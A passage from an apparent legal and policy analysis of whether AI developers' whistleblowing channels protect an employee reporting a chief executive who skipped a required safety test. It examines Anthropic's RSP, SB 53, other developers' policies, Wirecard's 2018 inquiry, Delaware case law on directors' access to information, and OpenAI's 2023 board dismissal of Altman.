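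The RSO approves relevant deployment decisions, so a chief executive who puts an untested model into internal use has probably either persuaded the RSO to approve it or gone around the RSO. The second rule would help the evaluator only if the RSO approved it, because the evaluator could then truthfully report the RSO's conduct as well, and a director would have to receive the report. If the chief executive went around the RSO, the evaluator would have nothing to accuse the RSO of and the rule would not apply, even though the chief executive's conduct would be worse.

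Even when the rule applies, the director who receives the report may be close to the accused. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as a director and his sister, Daniela Amodei, as chairperson of the board. Anthropic could satisfy the rule by sending a report about the RSO only to one of them. If it extended the rule to reports about the chief executive without changing the wording, it could comply by sending one to his sister, or even to him.

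Anthropic has a group of directors who would be better placed to receive a report about the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the votes in elections for the remaining seats. Directors whom the Trust elected therefore do not depend on the chief executive or the other founders for their seats. Anthropic could require that at least one of them receive any report about the chief executive, but the RSP does not include this requirement. The RSP does require Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly on risks, but those briefings need not cover reports of noncompliance.

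The RSP also requires Anthropic to update the board quarterly on reports of potential noncompliance, whether or not it has substantiated them, and to notify the board promptly once it has substantiated a report that involves a material safety risk. Neither provision has an exception for an accused director. A case manager who followed them literally would include the report about the chief executive in an update that the chief executive receives. SB 53 would allow Anthropic to leave the report out of the chief executive's copy, but the RSP contains no instruction to do so. If nobody has substantiated the report, the other directors might not hear of it until the next quarterly update.

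The omission is odd because another part of the RSP treats the chief executive as a possible source of danger. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls to stop insiders from using them to cause a catastrophe. It suggests restricting the ability of employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on using models. Anthropic has not committed to following these recommendations unilaterally. But a company that wants technical controls on its chief executive has the same reason to want a reporting channel that works for reports about the chief executive.

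The rule about board recipients would also be difficult to enforce. The RSP is voluntary and separate from the framework that Anthropic publishes under SB 53, so the Attorney General could probably enforce the rule only if that framework also contained it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could discover that no director had received a report about the RSO, but sending the chief executive a report about the chief executive would not break any commitment that the reviewer checks.

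AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic handled other legal violations and misconduct under separate policies that it had not published. One of them may well name a recipient for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and Nasdaq requires listed companies to make a code of conduct public. That code might name a recipient, though such codes tend to be general.

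### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Much less is public about the other developers. The main source is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety and surveyed them in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered its questions on whistleblowing. The institute also compared the published policies of eight developers, including Meta, which did not answer the survey.

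Google DeepMind relies on the code of conduct of its parent company, Google, and on several unpublished internal policies. The code sets out where employees can take a concern and forbids retaliation. In the survey, Google DeepMind listed many possible recipients for a report, including a board member or board committee, a dedicated ethics officer, the legal department and an independent third party. It also said that a whistleblower may escalate a case internally and to regulators if the company misses its deadlines. If the internal policies match these answers, an employee could send a report about a chief executive straight to a board member.

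Who could receive the report would depend on which chief executive it accused. Google DeepMind's chief executive is subordinate to the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet. An accusation against the head of Google DeepMind can therefore go to a more senior executive with the power to act on it, while one against the head of Alphabet can go only to the board, of which the accused is a member.

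Meta's code of conduct describes its reporting channels, including a hotline, and how the company investigates reports. The code also refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", which is the most likely place for a rule on accused executives, but the institute found no public copy. Such a rule would face an unusual obstacle at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the directors investigating a report about him.

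xAI gave the least encouraging answers. It told the institute that employees can report to a manager, human resources, the legal department or a public authority. It did not select a board member, an ethics officer or an independent third party, although the survey offered all of these. It also named only its compliance or legal department as responsible for overseeing the channel. On these answers, everybody inside xAI who could receive a report about the chief executive would work for the chief executive, and an employee who wanted another recipient would have to go to the authorities. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may have different rules.

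The institute did not include Microsoft in its comparison. Microsoft's general code of conduct sends employees to managers, human resources, the legal department or a compliance office, and offers a hotline for anonymous reports. Google and most large companies have similar arrangements.

Federal law requires the audit committee of a company listed on an American stock exchange to set up procedures for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years. SpaceX joined them in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Anthropic followed in November. Employees at these companies can therefore accuse the chief executive of falsifying revenue through a channel that independent directors set up. They generally can't use it to report that the chief executive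 skipped a safety test, unless the company also misled its investors about the test in a way that affected the accounts.

### Investigating senior management without approval

The Future of Life Institute's survey also asked how independent each company's whistleblowing function was. A company could choose one of three statements:

1. The function needs management's approval before it investigates a report.
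2. It can start and conduct investigations by itself, including investigations of senior management.
3. It can do all of this and can also engage outside experts without approval.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the third.

If this is accurate, staff at any of the four companies could open a case about the chief executive without first asking the chief executive, which would remove one serious obstacle for the evaluator. But the question covers only the authority to investigate. A company could truthfully choose the third statement even if the investigators reported to the accused and the chief executive decided what to do with their findings. The survey did not define "senior management", so a company might have been thinking of vice-presidents. Companies also did not have to say, for example, how often the function had investigated a senior leader. Every company knew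 that the institute would assess its answers, and the third statement was plainly the best one to choose.

The four companies gave the same answer, but that is poor evidence that their channels are equally independent, because their arrangements were quite different. xAI's whistleblowing function belonged to its compliance or legal department, and people making reports had no route to a director, whereas those at Google DeepMind could go to the board.

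A later question asked how the function gets technical expertise. Google DeepMind's answers included a budget to hire outside AI experts without management's approval, while OpenAI selected only the authority to consult AI experts inside the company. This is in tension with OpenAI's earlier answer, though it does not strictly contradict it, since outside "expertise" could mean a law firm. But the evaluator's case depends on the technical question of whether the test the framework required was ever run, or whether another test was equivalent. If the investigators can consult only OpenAI's own experts on that, they have to ask people who work for the accused.

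OpenAI's survey answers also differ from its current policy. In the survey, OpenAI said employees can report to a board member or board committee. The January 2026 policy, revised after the survey, does not list either as a place to take a concern. The list only gives examples, so OpenAI may still accept reports sent to a director, but an employee who had read only the policy would not know that this was possible.

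The survey answers are still useful. If a manager told an employee to get the chief executive's permission before opening a case, the employee or a journalist could point to the company's public statement that no permission is needed. But a survey answer is not a promise to the person who reports, and it does not protect an investigator from a chief executive who ignores it.

The table compares the reporting routes in the developers' written policies. "None" means the public text has no rule allowing or requiring the developer to withhold a report from a chief executive it accuses.

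| Developer | Who receives a report about the chief executive | Stated exception for an accused chief executive | Who applies the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct (January 2026) | Compliance or another internal team; the Audit Committee at OpenAI's discretion | None, but a conflict check limits who may investigate | Probably Compliance; the policy does not specify |
| OpenAI, AI Safety Concern (January 2026) | Compliance, which may escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee | None | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
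| Anthropic, reporting policy of December 2025 | The RSO | None; only reports about the RSO go to the President | The reporter |
| Anthropic, reporting policy of February 2026 | A leader whom the reporter chooses from a list that the public copy redacts | None | The reporter |
| Anthropic, RSP version 3.4 (July 2026) | The RSO or another executive, then the board in quarterly updates | None; a director must be among the recipients of a report about the RSO | The reporter chooses a recipient; nobody has the stated task of adding a director |
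| Google DeepMind (2025 survey) | A director, ethics officer, compliance, legal, human resources or an outside party | Unknown, because the internal policies are not public | Unknown |
| Meta (code of conduct) | The channels in the code, including a hotline | Unknown, because the complaint policy is not public | Unknown |
| xAI (2025 survey) | A manager, human resources, the legal department or a public authority | Unknown, because the policy is not public | Probably the compliance or legal department |

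## The staff who open, sort and investigate the report

SB 53's exception applies to the quarterly sharing of reports with officers and directors. By then, a vendor, a case manager, several experts and lawyers, and an investigator may all have read the report because they handle it. Taking the chief executive off the list of recipients doesn't change what these people know or whom they answer to, which in the fictional case is the accused.

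### From the vendor to the final decision

The table follows the evaluator's report through a typical process. Companies differ in the details, and one person may do several of these jobs.

| Who sees the report | Who usually chose them | How the chief executive could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline vendor | The legal or compliance department | An automatic alert goes to a shared inbox that an executive's assistant can open |
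| Case manager | The head of compliance | A regular briefing on new cases |
| Staff who check for conflicts of interest | Compliance or legal | They ask a possible investigator about ties to the chief executive |
| Technical experts | The case manager, often from the company's own staff | They ask the testing team for records of the missing test |
| Company lawyers | The general counsel | They send the chief executive a notice to preserve documents |
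| Investigator | Compliance, or the general counsel if it is an outside firm | A request to copy the chief executive's messages, or an invoice that an executive has to approve |
| Managers consulted on the outcome | The chief executive, directly or indirectly | Somebody asks for the chief executive's view before closing the case |

Most of these leaks can happen without bad faith. A case manager may tell the general counsel about every urgent new case on Monday, and the general counsel may mention the most serious ones to the chief executive on Tuesday, as with any other legal risk. Both are following a routine that works well for nearly every other report, and neither has decided to expose the evaluator.

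To preserve evidence, lawyers who expect a dispute normally tell the people involved not to delete anything, but such a notice would warn the chief executive. The company's IT staff can instead secretly copy the chief executive's mailbox from the server. They then know about the case too, and they need an instruction from someone with enough authority to order the copy.

The conflict check can also reveal the accusation, because the case manager has to ask people about their ties to the accused. A company can avoid this by choosing a few investigators in advance for cases about senior executives. The technical experts do not need the whole report. They can say whether a record of the test exists without learning that anyone has accused the chief executive, although a request for that one record may itself reveal a good deal.

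### Deciding whether the report accuses the chief executive

The case manager usually decides whether a report accuses an officer, and has an incentive to decide that it does not. Withholding an ambiguous report may offend the person at the top of the case manager's reporting line. Sending it to the chief executive by mistake will probably have no consequences for the case manager, since SB 53 requires no record of the decision. This incentive may lead a nervous case manager to conclude, sincerely, that the report accuses nobody in particular.

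A written record of the decision would make this harder. So would a second opinion from someone who does not work for the chief executive, at least when a report concerns something only a senior executive could have approved.

A harder problem is that an executive can have a strong motive to interfere with an inquiry even when the report does not accuse them. If the evaluator blames only the manager of the testing team, the chief executive who gave the order has as much to hide. A conflict-of-interest rule could cover this case, but everyone at the company ultimately works for the chief executive, so a rule that counted supervising the accused as a conflict would give the chief executive one in every case. A more workable rule would exclude any executive whose decisions the investigator will probably have to examine. The case manager would then have to judge on the first day whose decisions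 those are likely to be.

### Misconduct or a disagreement over policy

The case manager also decides whether the report alleges misconduct or merely disagrees with a policy. If they treat it as a disagreement, the company may never copy the chief executive's messages or interview the twelve others who know about the order.

Some reports only express disagreement with someone's judgment. If the framework let the chief executive decide how much testing was enough, and the evaluator thought the decision was bad, a misconduct inquiry would be the wrong response. But the framework in the fictional case requires a specific test before wide internal use. The case manager mainly has to establish whether that requirement applied to this model and whether anybody ran the test, and should find most of this in the framework and the testing records. The case manager needs an expert only if someone argues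 that another test was equivalent.

The experts' answer can depend heavily on how the case manager words the question. If the case manager asks whether it was reasonable to use the model without the test, a sympathetic expert can cite other safeguards and conclude that the chief executive made a defensible decision. The same expert would find it much harder to excuse the decision if asked whether the framework required the test and whether anyone ran it. AIWI could not tell whether the experts OpenAI consults on safety concerns come from inside or outside the company. Internal experts might include some of the twelve, who are witnesses.

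OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, the policy states, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This advice is sensible for difficult judgements, but an order to skip a required test could meet all three conditions and still break the framework.

Under SB 53, it would be a weak defence for the chief executive to say that the order changed the framework and so did not break it. LawAI notes that a company that materially modifies its framework must publish a justification, and an unpublished order to one team is poor evidence of a modification.

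Staff can also dismiss a report as a personal quarrel. OpenAI's definition of misconduct excludes "purely interpersonal issues" unless they raise policy or legal violations. Hotlines receive many complaints about difficult colleagues, so some such filter is necessary. But an evaluator who has already argued with the chief executive about testing is easy to portray as having a grudge.

### What company lawyers owe, and to whom

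A company's lawyers represent the company, not the person who makes a report. For this reason, the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group cited by AIWI, advises that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially if the legal department handles the reports. An evaluator who gives a company lawyer their name in confidence generally cannot stop the lawyer from passing it on within the company. The company also controls the legal privilege that can keep such conversations out of court. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not rule out claiming this privilege over reports and investigations, which could make retaliation harder to prove.

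However, the lawyers do not represent the chief executive either. Lawyers who tip off the chief executive and damage the inquiry may be failing the company, their client. If a company's lawyer learns that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially, California's professional rules require the lawyer to act, normally by referring the matter to a higher authority within the company. For a chief executive, that means the board. In the evaluator's case, the lawyer might doubt that the injury would be substantial, because SB 53's penalty is small for a company of this size, though the damage to its reputation could cost far more.

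Lawyers for companies with publicly traded shares may have a further duty under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, adopted in 2003. It works as follows:

1. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a "material violation" reports it to the general counsel, or to the general counsel and the chief executive.
2. The general counsel looks into it and, unless there was no violation, takes reasonable steps to make the company respond appropriately.
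3. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer reports the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

A lawyer who reasonably believes that the general counsel and chief executive would ignore the report can go straight to the directors.

The rule lets an honest lawyer bypass the chief executive, but it also allows the lawyer to begin by telling the accused. It covers only lawyers who practise before the SEC on the company's behalf, for example by advising on its filings, so an employment lawyer who handles hotline cases may not be covered. A junior lawyer can also satisfy the rule by telling a supervising lawyer.

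A "material violation" means a serious breach of securities law, a serious breach of fiduciary duty (the duties of loyalty and care that officers and directors owe the company) or something similar. Skipping a safety test is not obviously any of these. The best argument that the rule applies is that an officer who knowingly makes the company break the law breaches the duty of loyalty, at least in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. On that argument, the rule would cover the order if the chief executive knew that it violated SB 53 and the breach was serious enough.

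### Locking a named person out of the case

Hotline software can automate some of these decisions. Each case has a list of users who can open it. The software can remove a person named in the report from that list, hide the case from their searches and stop automatic alerts to them. NAVEX, the vendor Anthropic used in December 2025, has told employees of its client companies that it designed its EthicsPoint hotline to keep people named in a report from being notified of it or getting access to it.

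If a report accuses the chief executive, the lockout should take effect before any employee opens the case. The web form could ask whether the report concerns the chief executive, the general counsel or the head of compliance. If the evaluator ticked the box for the chief executive, the vendor's system would send the case straight to a director and nobody else at the company. Like Anthropic's choice of recipients, this routing would not depend on the case manager's judgement. Some people would tick the box to get attention for an ordinary complaint, but a director could easily send those cases back.

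A lockout fails if the evaluator does not know that the chief executive gave the order and so does not tick the box. It also does not cover copies that people make outside the software, such as an email to an expert or a spreadsheet of open cases. Because the company is the vendor's client, a company administrator may be able to restore the chief executive's access. The company could reduce this last risk by requiring a director's consent to any routing change and keeping a log that the administrator cannot edit.

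### Wirecard's inquiry in 2018

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after a huge accounting fraud. Like other large German companies, it had a management board of executives who ran it and a separate supervisory board that oversaw them. Jan Marsalek, its chief operating officer, sat on the management board and was responsible for the Asian business. In 2018, he gained power over an inquiry into that business.

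The inquiry began well. Rolfe's *FT Report* retells the Financial Times' account of the first weeks. On 26 March 2018, a whistleblower told Wirecard's senior lawyer in the region that finance staff in Singapore were inventing revenue. Daniel Steinhoff, the Munich lawyer responsible for compliance, flew to Singapore and on 13 April ordered copies of the suspects' email archives. On 4 May, the law firm Rajah & Tann delivered a preliminary report that described evidence of forgery or false accounting.

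Steinhoff described what happened next to a German parliamentary inquiry, as transcribed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/30* (2021). He had engaged the law firm himself. The head of the legal department then told him that the management board had discussed the investigation and chosen her "together with" Marsalek. His sentence breaks off there, but he confirmed that the board had taken him off the investigation, which he regarded as a punishment. He was able to rejoin it only later. A Financial Times interview with the regional lawyer, Pav Gill, republished by the NZ Herald, describes Marsalek as having "seized control of the investigation". Steinhoff's account suggests that Marsalek shared control with the head of the legal department.

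Marsalek probably learned of the findings from an ordinary briefing. *Wirecard Shares Sink As Theranos-Style Whistleblower Exposes Accounting Fraud*, an anonymous summary of the Financial Times' reporting, mentions a document dated 7 May for a meeting of the four most senior executives. After the meeting, the finance chief announced Marsalek's appointment by email. The summary is second-hand, but the *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020), by the accounting firm KPMG, also quotes the newspaper's description of a presentation with that date. Marsalek could also have heard earlier. Steinhoff testified that one of the two colleagues who alerted him worked on regulatory matters in a part of the business assigned to Marsalek.

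None of these accounts shows that the 2018 report accused Marsalek. The inquiry focused on Edo Kurniawan, who ran accounting and finance in the region. Germany's federal police, the BKA, now suspect that Marsalek and Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, had been inflating the company's accounts since 2015 at the latest, but the people handling the report in 2018 apparently did not know this. So an exception that depends on an accusation, like SB 53's, would probably not have covered him, and neither would software that locks out the people a report names. A rule excluding executives whose decisions the inquiry would have to examine probably would have covered him, because he ran the Asian business.

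Wirecard did not suspend the suspects, and the inquiry narrowed. According to Steinhoff, it was at first about whether revenue recorded in Singapore had flowed to the Indian business, but ended up being mainly about local irregularities. He thinks nobody ever really disproved the allegations, and that the scope had simply become one that allowed Wirecard to clear them up. KPMG found that the first law firm to examine the allegations had not saved all the accounting data and emails, and that complete data might have led to a different conclusion. KPMG did not attribute the missing data to Marsalek. In September 2018, Gill had to choose between resigning and being fired. Singapore Management University (2023) reports that days earlier he had refused to travel to Jakarta for a presentation because he feared for his safety.

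After the press revealed the inquiry in early 2019, Wirecard said that its own compliance team had found no evidence for the allegations but had found signs of "personal animosity between the employees involved", according to FinTech Futures' *Wirecard reveals investigation into accounting allegations*. Braun told analysts that the continuing investigation had found no proof either. GRIP's *‘Baron Münchhausen’?* quotes a letter in which Rajah & Tann objected that many of its initial suspicions "appear substantiated". Wirecard eventually reduced its 2017 revenue figure by €1.5 million. After the insolvency, Steinhoff's team concluded that a line of business supposedly responsible for more than half of Wirecard's revenue had most probably never existed.

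### Honest staff and legal penalties

Most people who handle reports probably try to do the job properly, and the Wirecard case offers some support for this. Gill took the allegations seriously, Steinhoff secured the emails more than three weeks before the executives' meeting, and Rajah & Tann put unwelcome findings in writing. Gill later said nothing would have happened if Steinhoff had not approved copying the emails.

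The law also gives staff reasons to handle reports honestly. In the United States, destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation can lead to 20 years in prison, and a lawyer who helps to conceal a crime can lose the right to practise. These penalties make it easier for staff to refuse an improper order, because a case manager can tell the chief executive that deleting the report might be a crime without accusing the chief executive of a cover-up.

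But the penalties mainly cover destroying evidence, lying and retaliating. A case manager who only tells the chief executive about the report does none of these, and SB 53 does not forbid it. European Union law goes further and requires member states to penalise people who breach the duty to keep a reporter's identity confidential. In California, a case manager who passes on an anonymous report may face only the company's own discipline, which the chief executive ultimately controls.

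Honest staff may also depend on the accused for their pay and for their understanding of the facts. In November 2019, Steinhoff, who was running Wirecard's new compliance department, asked Braun for a bonus of €30,000 and received it. He told the Bundestag committee that the bonus rewarded a very heavy workload, and nothing in his testimony shows that it influenced his work. He also said his team had attributed the missing documents to poor organisation in a fast-growing company, partly because the management board kept insisting that the business was basically sound.

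The main weakness at Wirecard was that the management board could take the inquiry away from the person running it. Steinhoff also had no specialist board committee to appeal to. The Irish Times' *McKinsey warned Wirecard a year ago to take ‘immediate action’ on controls* dates the supervisory board's risk and compliance committee to March 2019, the year after his removal. An honest case manager would be in a similar position if the chief executive could reassign the evaluator's report. To prevent this, a company could require a director's consent before anyone removes the investigator or narrows the inquiry.

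## The accused director's claim to see what the board sees

Requiring a director's consent helps little if the chief executive can get the file by asking for it as a director. SB 53 does not clearly forbid the company from sending the evaluator's report to the accused, so any right the chief executive has to demand it as a director depends mainly on the corporate law of the company's home state.

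Many large AI developers are incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance a stated public purpose against profit. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Meta probably still is too, though it was reportedly considering a move to Texas in early 2025. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Microsoft is a Washington corporation. Texas also lets directors inspect company records for purposes related to their role, but most of the case law on accused directors is from Delaware.

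### Equal access to board information

Under Delaware law, a director presumptively has a right to the same company information as the other directors. The state's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, has applied this rule for decades. In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, one of its judges, Laster (2013), called the right "essentially unfettered in nature" and wrote that a company cannot choose which directors receive which information.

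Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group. By his account, the other directors secretly arranged a deal that would transfer one of its best-known hotels to a fellow director's companies and, when he asked, told him nothing was happening. He learned of the deal the day before the vote, in an email with eleven documents totaling 385 pages. When he sued, the other directors tried to withhold the legal advice the company had received. Laster ordered them to hand over everything from before the meeting at which they openly excluded him.

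The rule exists because all directors are responsible for managing the company, and a director who lacks the facts cannot do that properly. The same reasoning covers legal advice. The company's lawyers advise the board as a whole, so each director counts as a client, and the company cannot keep the advice from one of them by claiming legal privilege. In a later case, *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*, Laster (2023) traced this principle to a 1987 dispute among four siblings on a family company's board. *Hyde Park* concerned a futures exchange whose managers and lawyers had cut a director out of talks about selling the company. Laster held that excluding him in secret had not reduced his rights.

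In 2020, in litigation over WeWork, Bouchard, then the head of the Court of Chancery, held that management cannot unilaterally keep a company's privileged information from a director. This is a problem for a case manager if the chief executive asks for the evaluator's report as a director. The case manager will have much stronger grounds for refusing if the other directors have instructed them to withhold it.

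Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporate statute also lets a director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If the company refuses, the director can enforce this right in court, where the company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper.

### When the other directors can withhold information

In *Kalisman*, Laster listed three recognised limits on a director's access: a prior agreement, an openly formed special committee, and a known conflict between the director and the company. He applied all three to privileged material (confidential communications with lawyers), and courts have said less about ordinary documents.

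A prior agreement might be a clause in the chief executive's contract under which reports accusing the chief executive go only to the independent directors. Laster noted that courts have not fully settled how far directors can sign away their right to information they need to do their duty.

A special committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice from the excluded director, at least as long as its work requires. But the board has to form the committee openly, with that director's knowledge. The law is unsettled on how much the committee must tell the rest of the board and whether it can keep its files closed after it has finished.

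The company can also withhold legal advice about a matter once the director's interests conflict with the company's so clearly that the director can't reasonably expect the company's lawyers to be acting for both. A conflict the other directors have concealed doesn't normally count. In the FairXchange case, Laster wrote that a company can notify the director of the conflict, and the director can then hire a lawyer or ask a court for the information.

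The leading example of a committee that worked comes from the broadcaster CBS, whose controlling shareholder wanted it to merge with Viacom. The board openly formed committees to consider the merger in 2016 and 2018, and instructed the company's officers, employees and agents to cooperate with them. Bouchard (2018), in *In re CBS Corporation Litigation*, held that the shareholder's three directors had no right to the committees' communications with their own lawyers, or even with CBS's regular lawyers. The three directors kept their access for other matters during those years. CBS also argued that the conflict had been obvious since 2005, but Bouchard declined to decide this without more evidence about when it arose and whether the three directors knew.

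Directors can sometimes get private legal advice before telling the accused anything. *Eric Gilmore v. Turvo, Inc* (Slights, 2019) is the closest case to the evaluator's. In 2019, the finance chief of Turvo, a software company, found at least $125,000 of entertainment charges on the company card of Eric Gilmore, its chief executive, and told one of the other three directors. The three spent the following days consulting a law firm that had never worked for Turvo or its board. They then called a meeting, asked Gilmore to leave the room and dismissed him as chief executive. Gilmore disputed the allegations and demanded the firm's earlier advice. The court refused his demand because the firm had been advising the three directors, not the board.

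However, Slights relied partly on the fact that different shareholders, with separate interests, had appointed Gilmore and the other three. Such separate interests may not exist at an AI developer. He did not decide whether the meeting was valid. He had ordered the law firm to hand over the relevant documents that were not privileged, so hiring separate lawyers would not have protected the evaluator's report if it were one of them.

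### Whether the chief executive could demand the evaluator's report

The chief executive cannot claim unequal access to the evaluator's report until the company shares it with the other directors. SB 53 requires the company to give the report to the six directors not accused in it at the next quarterly sharing. Delaware's equal-access rule then supports the chief executive's claim to a copy. SB 53 does not clearly override that claim, since the company can obey both laws by sending the report to all seven directors. No court appears to have decided how the two laws interact.

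Section 220(d) gives the chief executive another way to see the report, even before the quarterly sharing. A report that the company has broken the law would very probably count as a company record, although a judge might exclude private messages between two directors about it. The law firm Morris James notes that in *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016) the Court of Chancery limited directors' inspection to records that affect the corporation's rights, duties and obligations, and required their requests to be specific enough to match their purpose. The report plainly concerns the company's duties, and the chief executive could state a respectable purpose, such as checking whether the company had complied with its safety framework.

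A director's personal interest would not defeat the demand. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, resigned as chairman in July 2018 at the board's request, after a press report that he had used a racial slur on a conference call. He remained a director and demanded documents about how the board had treated him. The company argued that he only wanted to clear his name. Bouchard (2019), in *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc*, found that Schnatter also had a genuine concern about whether the other directors had done their duty, and ruled for him on the four categories of documents still in dispute, subject to some limits.

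The chief executive would lose if the company proved that the real aim of the demand was to find and punish the evaluator. Laster wrote in *Kalisman* that a company can't refuse a director information because it fears misuse, since it can sue a director who misuses it, though concrete evidence of a planned misuse might change the result. Suing the chief executive later would do little for an evaluator who has already lost their job. In an earlier case that Bouchard discusses, a waste company defeated a director's demand by proving that he was willing to compete with it and deeply resented its other owners. A message in which the chief executive vowed to find the "leaker" might be enough proof here. A judge could also order the identifying details removed before the chief executive sees the report.

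Litigation would at least give the company time. Schnatter made his demand on 18 July 2018 and won on 15 January 2019, almost six months later. After a similar delay, an investigator in the evaluator's case should have copied every relevant message. However, the chief executive would learn from the refusal that the company had something to withhold.

California law may give the chief executive a stronger claim. Section 1602 of its Corporations Code gives directors an "absolute right" to inspect corporate records. As written, it also covers companies incorporated in other states that have their main office in California, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In 2020, a Delaware judge held that a shareholder of the vaping company Juul could not use California's parallel provision for shareholders, because Delaware law governs a Delaware corporation's internal affairs. The same reasoning probably applies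 to directors, but a California court might disagree.

The table applies the Delaware cases to what the other six directors might do about the evaluator's report.

| What the six directors do | Can they withhold information from the chief executive? | What the chief executive learns at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on an agreement that the chief executive signed on appointment | Probably, but the limits of such agreements are untested | Nothing about this report |
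| Form a special committee after the report arrives | Yes for the committee's legal advice; probably for the report itself while the inquiry lasts | That the board is investigating something without them |
| Use a committee that the board created earlier for reports about executives | Probably, but no court seems to have applied the openness rule to such a committee's secret inquiry | Nothing about this report |
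| Consult separate lawyers privately | Yes for the advice, on facts like Turvo's; not clearly for the report | Nothing, unless somebody has to approve the bill |
| Discuss the report in a closed session with the company's usual lawyer | Doubtful, unless the chief executive already knows of the conflict | That the session took place |

Forming a committee in response to the report is legally safest, but the vote warns the accused. The board can avoid this by adopting the committee's charter while nobody is accused. The charter should state that any report about an executive director goes to the committee and stays there, and that the company's lawyers and staff must assist it in confidence. The chief executive would see the charter, and probably vote on it, so the board could argue that it had acted openly even though each inquiry began in secret. *CBS* supports this argument, because Bouchard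 relied on the wording of the resolutions that created the committees and on the fact that this wording could not have surprised the excluded directors. But those directors also knew which merger the committees were considering, whereas the chief executive would not know that the evaluator had reported anything.

A company may be able to withhold privileged communications from an accused director even if they slightly predate the committee investigating him. Papa John's contacted a law firm two days before its board formed a committee to investigate Schnatter. The Delaware Court of Chancery, in its final order in *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc* (2019), protected the firm's privileged communications from those two days. The protection applied even if Schnatter had not known that a committee was coming, because he had no reason to think that the firm was acting for him.

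A closed session offers less protection. Many boards hold one at every meeting, so one more need not alarm the chief executive, but a director who leaves the room does not give up the right to read the minutes by doing so. If the board has voted beforehand that the independent directors will handle complaints about executives in those sessions, those directors begin to resemble a committee. Courts have not settled whether that resemblance is enough to keep the minutes from an accused director.

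### Silence, lies and notice of a vote

Delaware judges have tolerated silence more than deception. When the other directors of Morgans misled Kalisman, they lost the chance to argue that the conflict had begun earlier. If the chief executive asks an independent director whether anyone has made an accusation, "I can't discuss the committee's work" is a much safer answer than "no".

The directors can investigate quietly, but they have to meet if they want to dismiss the chief executive. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), a software company's directors chose not to warn its chief executive before dismissing him at a regular board meeting, and Delaware's Supreme Court let the dismissal stand. But according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO*, the opinion strongly implies that directors must receive notice of the specific agenda items for a special meeting, which a board calls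 for a particular purpose. The court did not have to decide this.

Two years later, Strine (2016), then the state's chief justice, wrote in *Optimiscorp v. Waite* that the court was uncomfortable with the idea that cliques of directors may "sandbag a fellow director". He left the rule for later cases to develop. In one of those cases, a notice proposed a bigger role for an officer whom the board then voted to remove. Mondaq's *Bait and switch board meetings* reports that the Court of Chancery found the notice misleading and treated the removal of that officer and another as voidable, so both kept their posts. The court held that all directors must get fair notice of a special meeting's agenda. According to Morris James, the removals were voidable even though the majority would have won the vote three to two anyway.

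The six directors therefore cannot safely call a special meeting "to discuss strategy" and use it to dismiss the chief executive. They probably don't have to announce their plan before a regular meeting, as long as they do not mislead anyone. In 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's ruling that struck down decisions from a regular meeting because one director had deceived another to get enough people to attend.

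### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023, a Delaware nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI. Three members were executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent directors. Sutskever gave the independent directors a memo that neither Altman nor Brockman received, and the four of them later dismissed Altman.

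Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that one of the three independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support the concerns about Altman he had already raised with them (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it only to those three directors. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak.

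Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman. Withholding the Altman memo from Altman and Brockman kept it from a third of the board, including its chair. Sutskever thought he had probably shown it to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it to the independent directors.

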